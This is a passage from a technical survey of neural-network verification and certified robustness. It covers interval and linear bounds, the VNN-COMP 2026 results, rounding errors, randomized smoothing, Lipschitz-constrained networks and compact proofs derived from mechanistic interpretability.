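Then a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −1 and 2. The true range is 0 to 1, because y equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. For y to reach −1, x would have to be 0 for the first unit and 2 for the second. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it does not account for both units sharing an input. The method is sound because its interval contains every possible output, but the interval is too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

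In wide networks this loss becomes severe. Let n be the number of units in each layer, and let the weights be random with mean zero and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training ReLU networks. If every input to a layer has an interval of radius r, each output's radius is r times the sum of the absolute values of n weights. For Gaussian weights this is about

n · √(2/n) · √(2/π) · r = 2√(n/π) · r ≈ 1.13√n · r.

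At width 256, each linear layer multiplies the radius by 18. The ReLU step then roughly halves the average radius, so the radius grows by a factor of about 9 per layer.

A typical perturbation hardly grows. If each input moves up or down by r at random, most of the contributions to a unit's sum cancel, and the sum changes by about 1.4r. The ReLU step blocks about half of these changes, which brings their root-mean-square size back to r. Intervals grow because they allow every unit to receive its worst-case perturbation at the same time.

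| Width | Typical change | Limit on the worst possible change | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.4 | 1,450 | 120,000 |
| 1,024 | 1.4 | 2,900 | 3.8 million |

*Size of the change after five linear layers with ReLU units between them, as a multiple of the input radius, calculated for random weights. The limit in the third column follows from the spectral norm of these matrices, about 2.8.*

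Quadrupling the width doubles the limit on the worst change but multiplies the interval radius by 32. Interval certificates therefore loosen as width grows, and they loosen exponentially with depth. The exact factors will differ in a trained network, since its weights are no longer random.

### Linear relaxations and branching

CROWN, a widely used method, encloses each unit's output between two linear functions instead of two numbers. In the example, the input to b ranges from −1 to 1. Over that range the ReLU function lies below the line x/2, which joins its endpoints, and above the line s(x − 1) for any slope s between 0 and 1. Since a = x here, this gives

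x − x/2 ≤ y ≤ x − s(x − 1).

The left side is never below 0. With s = 1, the right side is 1, so the bounds match the true range exactly. This happens because the terms in x cancel before any numbers are substituted. Choosing s = 0 instead loosens the upper bound to 2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound.

Linear bounds are exact for a unit that is always on or always off, but an unstable unit, whose input can have either sign, adds an error. Consider

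y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum is 2. Each unit's input z runs from −2 to 2, so the best upper line is (z + 2)/2. The two lines add up to x₁ + 2, which reaches 3. Changing slopes doesn't help, because the upper line is already the lowest one possible.

Branch and bound removes the error by splitting the problem at an unstable unit. If the first unit is off, only the second contributes and the bound falls to 2. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits the second unit as well. With both on, y = 2x₁, and with only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂. Both are at most 2, so three cases complete the proof. In general, k unstable units can require 2^k cases, although good bounds close most branches early. If the network has only a few inputs, it is often better to split the input set into smaller boxes.

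The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove. On its 120 tests, a deliberately simple tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branching proved 28 properties. α,β-CROWN, which adds branching, proved 96 and found counterexamples to the other 24.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. Certified training bounds the class scores over the whole input set and penalizes the network when the worst scores within those bounds would give a wrong answer. This favours weights that keep the bounds narrow, but it restricts what the network can learn.

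The competition includes image classifiers trained this way, each in a normal and a wide version. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no image within the radius gets a different label.

| Data and radius | Version | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
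| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

*Results from Ladner and colleagues, who ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.*

The loss of accuracy is large. An ordinary ResNet18 in Bazinet and colleagues' experiments classifies about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the networks trained for a radius of 8/255 classify 57% correctly.

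These pairs are also the competition's closest thing to a controlled test of size. The wide networks are slightly more accurate in all three settings, but at the two smaller radii the verifier leaves more images unresolved for them. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but it may not be less robust. If every unresolved image were safe, the wide network would score 74.6% and the normal one 72.6%, so some of the loss may come from the verifier running out of time.

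### The 2026 competition

The report on VNN-COMP 2026 lists 13 tools, up from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). The 2026 tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, having also won in 2025. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, and the third-placed tool scored 1,814. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 3,373 specifications in the main track and Vibecheck settled 92%, counting both proofs and counterexamples.

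| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Object recognition under camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
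| Power-grid control | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |

*Selected benchmarks from Ladner and colleagues.*

Parameter count is a poor predictor of verification failure. VGG16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the VGG16 specifications and only 123 of the 200 for the transformers.

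The input sets for the largest networks are often small or have few dimensions. Several VGG16 specifications let only some pixels change, as few as one, and the competition report does not give the size of the changes. The image generators have five inputs, each with a narrow range, and the lattice networks have two inputs. In the object-recognition benchmark, thousands of pixel values vary, but only as much as they would if the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

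Verifiers can also handle networks with complicated nonlinear functions. The power-grid networks contain sines, cosines and sigmoids, but at most 402 inputs vary, and α,β-CROWN settled all but one specification. The hard cases combine thousands of varying inputs with many nonlinear steps that the bounds leave unsettled. In a transformer, attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into proportions. The verifier relaxes these steps, and the error from each relaxation carries into the next.

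These comparisons are rough because the people who propose a benchmark also choose its difficulty. For the vision transformers, which face perturbations of 1/255, they removed images that simple CROWN-like bounds could certify and images for which an attack found a counterexample. They selected the CIFAR-100 images in much the same way but kept some with counterexamples. This selection would make a network of any size look harder to verify.

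Soundness is also hard to check. When the true answer is unknown, the organizers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 vision-transformer specifications, far more than the winner. However, it came tenth overall, and the organizers marked ten of its answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. ACT's vision-transformer result needs an independent check because most of the counterexamples were filtered out of this benchmark, so an unsound tool could easily go undetected. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can verify. Such proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, whose code an AI system largely wrote, although the organizers marked none of its answers in the main track as incorrect.

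### Rounding errors

Most verifiers assume that networks compute with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that the function never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program that computes it.

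Rounding also depends on the order of operations, so the same weights can give different outputs on different hardware. The difference matters when an output is very close to the limit in the specification, and it can be larger in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that some AI chips mainly use. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step, which makes the certificate looser. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

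The alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small programs, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no verdict for the rest. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Guarantees about the exact program are therefore limited to far smaller networks than guarantees about the idealized function.

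To allow for rounding, the competition gives a tool full points for a counterexample whose output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but it does not count that counterexample against another tool that claimed a proof. The input must still lie exactly inside the stated set, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment.

### Verifying single layers of language models

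Current verifiers can give useful bounds for parts of a large language model, but not for the entire model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies verifiers to the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a layer's internal vector from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. People label the features and use them to explain what the model is computing. The explanation is reliable only if the simplified network closely matches the original.

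Ladner and Althoff measure the match as follows.

1. They take a sentence, choose a target word and make paraphrases by changing earlier words.
2. They run the language model on every version and record the internal vector at the target word. The smallest box that contains all these vectors is the input set.
3. A verifier finds a number δ such that, everywhere in the box, no coordinate of the stand-in's output differs from the original by more than δ.
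4. An attack searches the box for the largest difference it can find, which gives a lower limit on the best possible δ.

For an early layer of GPT-2, the certified bound on the autoencoder's error is below 1 for a typical sentence. Paraphrasing the sentence can change the model's internal vector by about as much. Both the certified error and the error that attacks find are much larger in later layers, so loose bounds are not the only cause of the increase.

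At this level, keeping the bounds tight is harder than computing them. A typical check takes 1.4 minutes on a laptop, and the computation grows with the square of the model's internal width times the number of features. Ladner and Althoff verified an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. But in one GPT-2 layer, increasing the radius of the input box from 0.01 to 0.1 raised the median certified error from 11 to 320. For the Llama autoencoder, the certified error at one layer was about 4 times the error that attacks found when one word changed, and about 10 times when a language model rephrased the sentence.

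Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified error on the paraphrase boxes by about 90% in one GPT-2 layer. As with image classifiers, this training worsened performance on ordinary inputs, which the autoencoder reconstructed somewhat less accurately. For the smallest box, with a radius of 0.01, retraining raised the median certified error from 11 to 30.

Each of these results covers a box around vectors recorded at one layer, and none proves that every paraphrase in a stated set leads to a vector inside that box. They therefore don't certify the language model's behaviour. To connect the layers, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately and then showing that every output of one block falls within the box verified for the next. They acknowledge that their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in one GPT-2 layer.

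*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that the token receiving the most attention stays the same when the input vectors change slightly. Its method preserves more of the structure of attention than CROWN does.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | CROWN | No change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first layer | 0.001 | 70% | 44% | 73% |
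| GPT-2, second layer | 0.001 | 48% | 0.2% | 78% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41% | 0.8% | 91% |

*Share of cases in which the most-attended token stays the same, from Zhang and colleagues.*

In the second layer, the gap between certified and apparent stability grows from 30 points in GPT-2 to 50 in GPT-2 medium, a wider model, even though the radius is half as large. Zhang and colleagues list this growth with width as a limitation. The time per example also rises, from about 22 seconds to 2,700. Beyond the first layer, their method estimates one error term from samples and adds a safety factor, so the stability figures there are not strict proofs. By their calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so even a strict proof would not cover replacing a single word.

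## Robustness certificates from added noise and Lipschitz limits

A verifier that follows a set of inputs through every layer usually gets looser bounds as a network widens. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks can both provide guarantees for a whole region of inputs without this step. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs on noisy copies of an input. Lipschitz-constrained networks restrict the weights so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs.

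Both methods usually measure distance as L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one value, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 values.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and turn it into a smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value. If that class has a probability of at least p, with p above 1/2, then g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

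R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

The proof for two classes has four steps.

1. Suppose an adversary changes x by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ but keeps its shape, so it still overlaps the original cloud.
2. Of all the classifiers that give the top class probability p around x, find the one for which this probability falls most after the move. An argument from hypothesis testing shows that this worst case has a flat boundary between the classes, perpendicular to δ.
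3. That boundary lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the top class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹.
4. This probability stays above 1/2 as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues write that the theorem "assumes nothing about f", and neither the parameter count N nor the architecture appears in the radius. A larger network gets a larger certified radius if it recognizes the image more consistently under noise. At σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16.

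p and σ alone are not enough to prove a radius larger than R, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R. Proving a larger radius requires more information about f. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), for example, derives a radius that also uses a limit on how fast f's outputs can change.

### The price of sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence bound on its probability, as in an exact held-out test. They set each certificate's failure probability, α, to 0.1%.

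The number of copies limits the radius, because even if f gives the same answer for all n copies, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n).

| Noisy copies | Largest radius, σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

*Calculated from the formula of Cohen and colleagues with α = 0.001.*

Using ten times as many copies raises the limit by less than a fifth. Adding more noise raises it proportionally but also makes the image harder to recognize.

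Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images with the same number of noisy copies per image would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a class without certifying a radius requires far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An adversary can also force abstentions by altering an image so that the vote is nearly tied.

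Larger models take more computation to certify because every noisy copy of the input needs a full run of the network, though model size does not appear in the formula for the radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual 10,000 to 100,000 samples as infeasible for larger classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports almost ten times faster certification by calculating the effect of noise on a linear approximation of the network. It also reports far higher certified accuracies than sampling gives, but a radius calculated this way is guaranteed only if the calculation bounds the approximation error.

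### Denoising before classifying

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images because they weren't trained on any, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. Since the theorem holds for any f, it still applies when f is the denoiser and classifier combined. The denoiser was a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, and the classifier had 305 million parameters. They retrained neither network. They ran only one denoising step because the standard many-step process added false details that caused classification errors.

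| Method | Parameters | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 26 million | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 552 + 305 million | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Jang and colleagues, 2024 | 552 + 87 million | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 90 million | 63.0% | 45.6% | 28.0% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 177 million | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

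*Certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure is for the best of three noise levels at that radius. Where there are two parameter counts, the first is the denoiser's.*

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) report the highest figures here in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. They fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images, leaving out those in which the denoiser had changed the subject. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) also report state-of-the-art ImageNet results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, achieved by training the classifier on cases where the denoiser misjudges the noise.

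The clearest evidence about size comes from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), in which Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a single network to do both jobs. At σ = 0.5, increasing the network from 90 to 177 million parameters on the same data raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 45.6% to 51.2%, but accuracy at radius 0 only from 67.2% to 68.2%. The larger network improved mainly by giving more consistent answers under noise. They tested on only 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points.

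Other comparisons show that data and fine-tuning can matter more than size. Lei and colleagues reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a classifier of about 90 million parameters and got a certified accuracy of 61.0% at radius 0.5. Jang and colleagues reached 71.9% with a classifier of almost the same size. Their classifier had been pretrained on about two billion captioned images, and they fine-tuned only 1% of its parameters.

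Carlini and colleagues separated some of these effects on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, a 36-million-parameter classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 63.0% for an 87-million-parameter classifier pretrained on a larger dataset. Fine-tuning the smaller classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, enough to match the larger one without the extra size or data.

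### What the smoothed guarantee covers

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not f itself, so a developer has to deploy the smoothed version, which is less accurate on ordinary images. Carlini and colleagues' classifier gets 88.6% of ImageNet images right without noise, but its smoothed version gets 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.

No single noise level works well at every radius. With σ = 0.25, their smoothed classifier has the best result at radius 0.5 but cannot certify anything at radius 1. A row of the table above can therefore combine results from several classifiers, and no single deployed system would achieve all the accuracies in it.

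*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ depend on the image. A second smoothed network sets the level, which is guaranteed to stay the same within a certified radius of the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On ImageNet, this gave a single classifier with certified accuracies of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. In the same tests, an existing classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at the two smaller radii (64.4% and 52.4%) but certified nothing at radius 2.

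An L2 radius also covers only a small change per pixel when every pixel can change. If each of an image's d pixel values changes by r, the L2 distance is r√d, so a radius of R covers a change of R/√d in every value at once. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1 covers about two thirds of one brightness step (1/255). Covering a full step, a common perturbation size in formal verification, requires a radius of 1.52. Jang and colleagues certify 45.8% of images at radius 1.5. Covering eight steps would require a radius of about 12, far beyond the sampling limits above.

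Higher resolution need not weaken the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognizable under more noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels, for example, cuts the noise by a factor of 4. If the smaller averaged image is enough to identify the subject, the noise level σ and the certified radius R can grow as fast as √d, which keeps the guaranteed change per pixel constant.

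Each certificate applies to the neighbourhood of one image, but certifying a random sample of images also gives an average-case guarantee. Jang and colleagues certified 60.1% of 1,000 randomly chosen images at radius 1. Hoeffding's inequality then implies, with 99% confidence, that the method would certify at least about 55% of new images from the same source at this radius.

### Networks that cannot stretch distances

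A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Smoothing creates such a limit from outside the network. Cohen and colleagues note that later work showed that Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability is Lipschitz with K = 1/σ, which gives another proof of their theorem. Building the limit into the weights instead makes noise and sampling unnecessary.

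Suppose a network's vector of class scores is K-Lipschitz and the top score leads the next by a margin m. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2·K times the distance the input moves. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

m / (√2·K),

a standard result that *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses. With K = 1, a margin of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14, or 36/255, which is a common test radius for these networks. One run of the network gives the answer and the certificate, with no failure probability.

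It is hard to find a K that is both small and close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' separate limits gives a valid K, but in an ordinary network this product is usually enormous, as in the norm-based generalization bounds. Dividing each layer's weights by the layer's largest stretch factor makes K = 1, but if a layer then shrinks most directions, the margins shrink too. Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they preserve distances exactly, so K stays at 1 however wide or deep the network is.

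Keeping matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation. Earlier methods rebuilt each matrix from unconstrained numbers with operations such as matrix inversion, and most of the resulting networks had 32 million parameters or fewer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix multiplications and, after each pass through the data, replaces the updated matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one.

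They also removed convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels. They proved that a convolution applied to one channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps flip the sign of its pixel values. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

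### Scaling Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters

Hu and colleagues varied the width of 32-layer networks on a 400-class subset of ImageNet.

| Width | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | about 130 million | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512 million | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

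*Results from Hu and colleagues, with parameter counts calculated from the sizes of their other networks.*

Each doubling of the parameter count adds 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. But the share of correct answers that the network can certify rises only from 57% to 58%, so certified accuracy improves mainly because larger networks classify more images correctly.

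Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going from 64 to 128 left it at about 27%. Among networks with a billion parameters, those with 32 layers did best. These differences are uncertain because a network with 128 layers and a width of 2,048 appears in both comparisons, with certified accuracies of 26.8% and 28.9%, a gap as large as the gain from doubling the parameters.

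On small datasets, larger networks need more data to benefit. For CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues therefore added images from a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

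*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, from Hu and colleagues.*

Without generated images, quadrupling the model's size lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points. Adding the images at the same size raised accuracy by 11.6 points, and then doubling the parameters raised it by only another 0.9.

Whether a larger network achieves higher certified accuracy also depends on its design. On Tiny-ImageNet at radius 36/255, one earlier design reached 23.2% with 1.1 billion parameters, less than another design with 39 million. LipNeXt reached 32.0% with 64 million parameters and 35.0% with 256 million.

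The results for the full ImageNet dataset mix all three factors. At radius 36/255, LipNeXt certified 40.3% with 1 billion parameters and 41.2% with 2 billion. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with generated training images. The extra images thus closed most of the gap between BRONet and the larger LipNeXt, which has a new design and over 20 times as many parameters. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4%, eight points more than the previous best network, but that network had only 51 million parameters.

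Smoothing still certifies more than twice the share of images that LipNeXt does at that radius. Jang and colleagues reach 60.1%, but their method needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image, and their classifier was pretrained on billions of outside images. Hu and colleagues leave training on large image–text collections to future work, so it remains unknown how much of the gap comes from data.

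## Accuracy proofs built from mechanistic explanations

Formal verifiers use a network's weights but no description of the procedure the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure by examining the parts of a trained network. A good explanation can shorten a proof, because one case can then cover all the inputs that the network handles in the same way. Gross and colleagues proposed using such explanations to construct "compact proofs", which establish lower bounds on accuracy over every possible input with far less computation than running the network on each one.

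The 151 networks trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 differ only in their random seeds. Each is small, with about 8,300 parameters.

### How the network finds the largest number

The network has one single-head attention layer and an internal width of 32. It gives its answer at the last input position, where attention weights each of the four numbers and the network combines information from them in those proportions. The calculation splits into three parts, and a 64 × 64 table can describe each one.

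- The QK (query–key) circuit sets the attention weights. Its table gives the attention score that each number receives, depending on which number is last.
- The OV (output–value) circuit determines how attending to a number changes the score of each possible answer.
- The direct path lets the last number affect the answer scores without going through attention.

In the QK table, one pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next. Whichever number is last, the attention score rises steadily with the size of the number attended to, so each step up multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4. The OV table mostly copies. For example, attending to 50 raises the score for the answer 50 by about 22 more than it raises the average score for the other answers. Copying becomes unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters for roughly 0.01% of inputs.

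Suppose the input is 3, 50, 10, 49. With these average figures, 50 gets 77% of the attention and 49 gets 23%, so the answer 50 leads by about 12 points. If the input is 49, 50, 49, 49, then 50 gets only 53% and leads by 1.5 points. Entries in the direct path have a typical size of 2.5, so they could reverse this smaller lead. A proof has to account for such near-ties even though the explanation "attend to the largest number and copy it" is correct.

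### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is at most the network's true accuracy. The record of running the program is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program uses the worst possible value. A wrong explanation therefore lowers the certified accuracy but cannot make the proof invalid.

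Their "cubic" proof works as follows.

1. Fix the largest number, the last number, and how many of the other three positions contain something smaller than the largest.
2. Take one smaller number, fill all those positions with copies of it, and check that the largest number still wins under the least favourable ordering. Repeat this for every smaller number.
3. Combine the numbers that passed. Attention takes a weighted average, so if the network is right with copies of each number, it is also right with any mixture of them. If 45 numbers pass when there are two positions to fill, those 45 checks certify 3 × 45², or 6,075, inputs.
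4. Add up the certified inputs and divide by the total.

Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this proof only requires knowing that the network gets its answer by attending to a single token. The proof treats everything else as error.

Shorter proofs use more of the explanation. The "sub-cubic" proofs group together all numbers well below the largest, since these get little attention, and find the worst case for each part of the network separately. These worst cases can be impossible to combine. Suppose one part contributes −y and another y ± 0.1, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is never below −0.1, but adding their separate minimums gives −10.1. If the second part is known to depend mainly on y, moving its average for each y into the first part before minimizing recovers the −0.1 bound. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick.

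| Proof | Growth in cost | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1)·k·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | same | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplified direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Simplified direct path, fewer tricks | same | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |
| Simplified attention, matrices not multiplied out | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

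*Averages over 151 networks, from Gross and colleagues. Here v is the number of possible tokens, k the length of the input and d the network's width.*

Switching from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof reduces computation by a factor of 16 and certified accuracy by 25 percentage points. At a fixed proof length, using less of the explanation can reduce certified accuracy even more. The bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. Among proofs that treat the QK table as a single pattern, certified accuracy tended to be higher when that pattern was more dominant.

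### Longer inputs and larger vocabularies

The cubic proof avoids the exponential growth in cost that makes brute force infeasible for longer inputs.

| Input length | Possible numbers | Brute force (operations) | Cubic proof (operations) | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
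| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |

*Results from Gross and colleagues.*

For 20 numbers, brute force would need about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. The networks' estimated accuracy stays at 99.5% or above throughout, so the guarantee loosens slowly as the problem grows. These tests varied the task but kept the network at one layer.

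With a vocabulary of 50,000 and inputs of 1,000 tokens, v³k² is about 10²⁰, far less than the number of operations needed to train a large language model. The amount of computation alone would therefore not rule out a cubic proof at that scale. But the proof relies on the structure of a one-layer network that retrieves a single token, and nobody has a comparable explanation of a full language model.

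Held-out testing gives a much tighter bound for this task, because anyone can generate fresh inputs. A network with 99.92% accuracy would make about eight errors on 10,000 random inputs, which is enough to certify an accuracy of 99.8% at δ = 0.01. The compact proof has no failure probability, however, and it can be adapted to other input distributions. Gross told Filan that reweighting the cases to emphasize the inputs that matter most wouldn't change the proof strategy, but might make the bound much worse.

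### Structureless error

The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embedding (which turns numbers into vectors), the query matrix, the key matrix, and the embedding again. Multiplying them out takes about v²d operations. A proof whose length grows only in proportion to the number of parameters has to bound the product without calculating it.

Removing the main patterns from the four matrices leaves remainders that look like random noise. The product of these remainders stays small because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Proving that they cancel requires either explaining why they do or carrying out the full multiplication.

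In slides on their paper, Gross and colleagues compare ways of bounding this kind of error. They look at the largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product, since attention weights depend only on such differences.

| Method | Largest row difference |
|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and measure | 1.8 |
| Multiply everything out and double the largest absolute entry | 2.0 |
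| Multiply out part of the product and bound the rest | 5.7 |
| Bound each multiplication in turn | 97 |

For a product AB, the last method finds the largest difference within each row of B, multiplies it by the absolute value of the matching entry of A, and adds the results. This ignores the signs in A, so it assumes no terms cancel. All four values are valid bounds, but the last is 54 times the true value.

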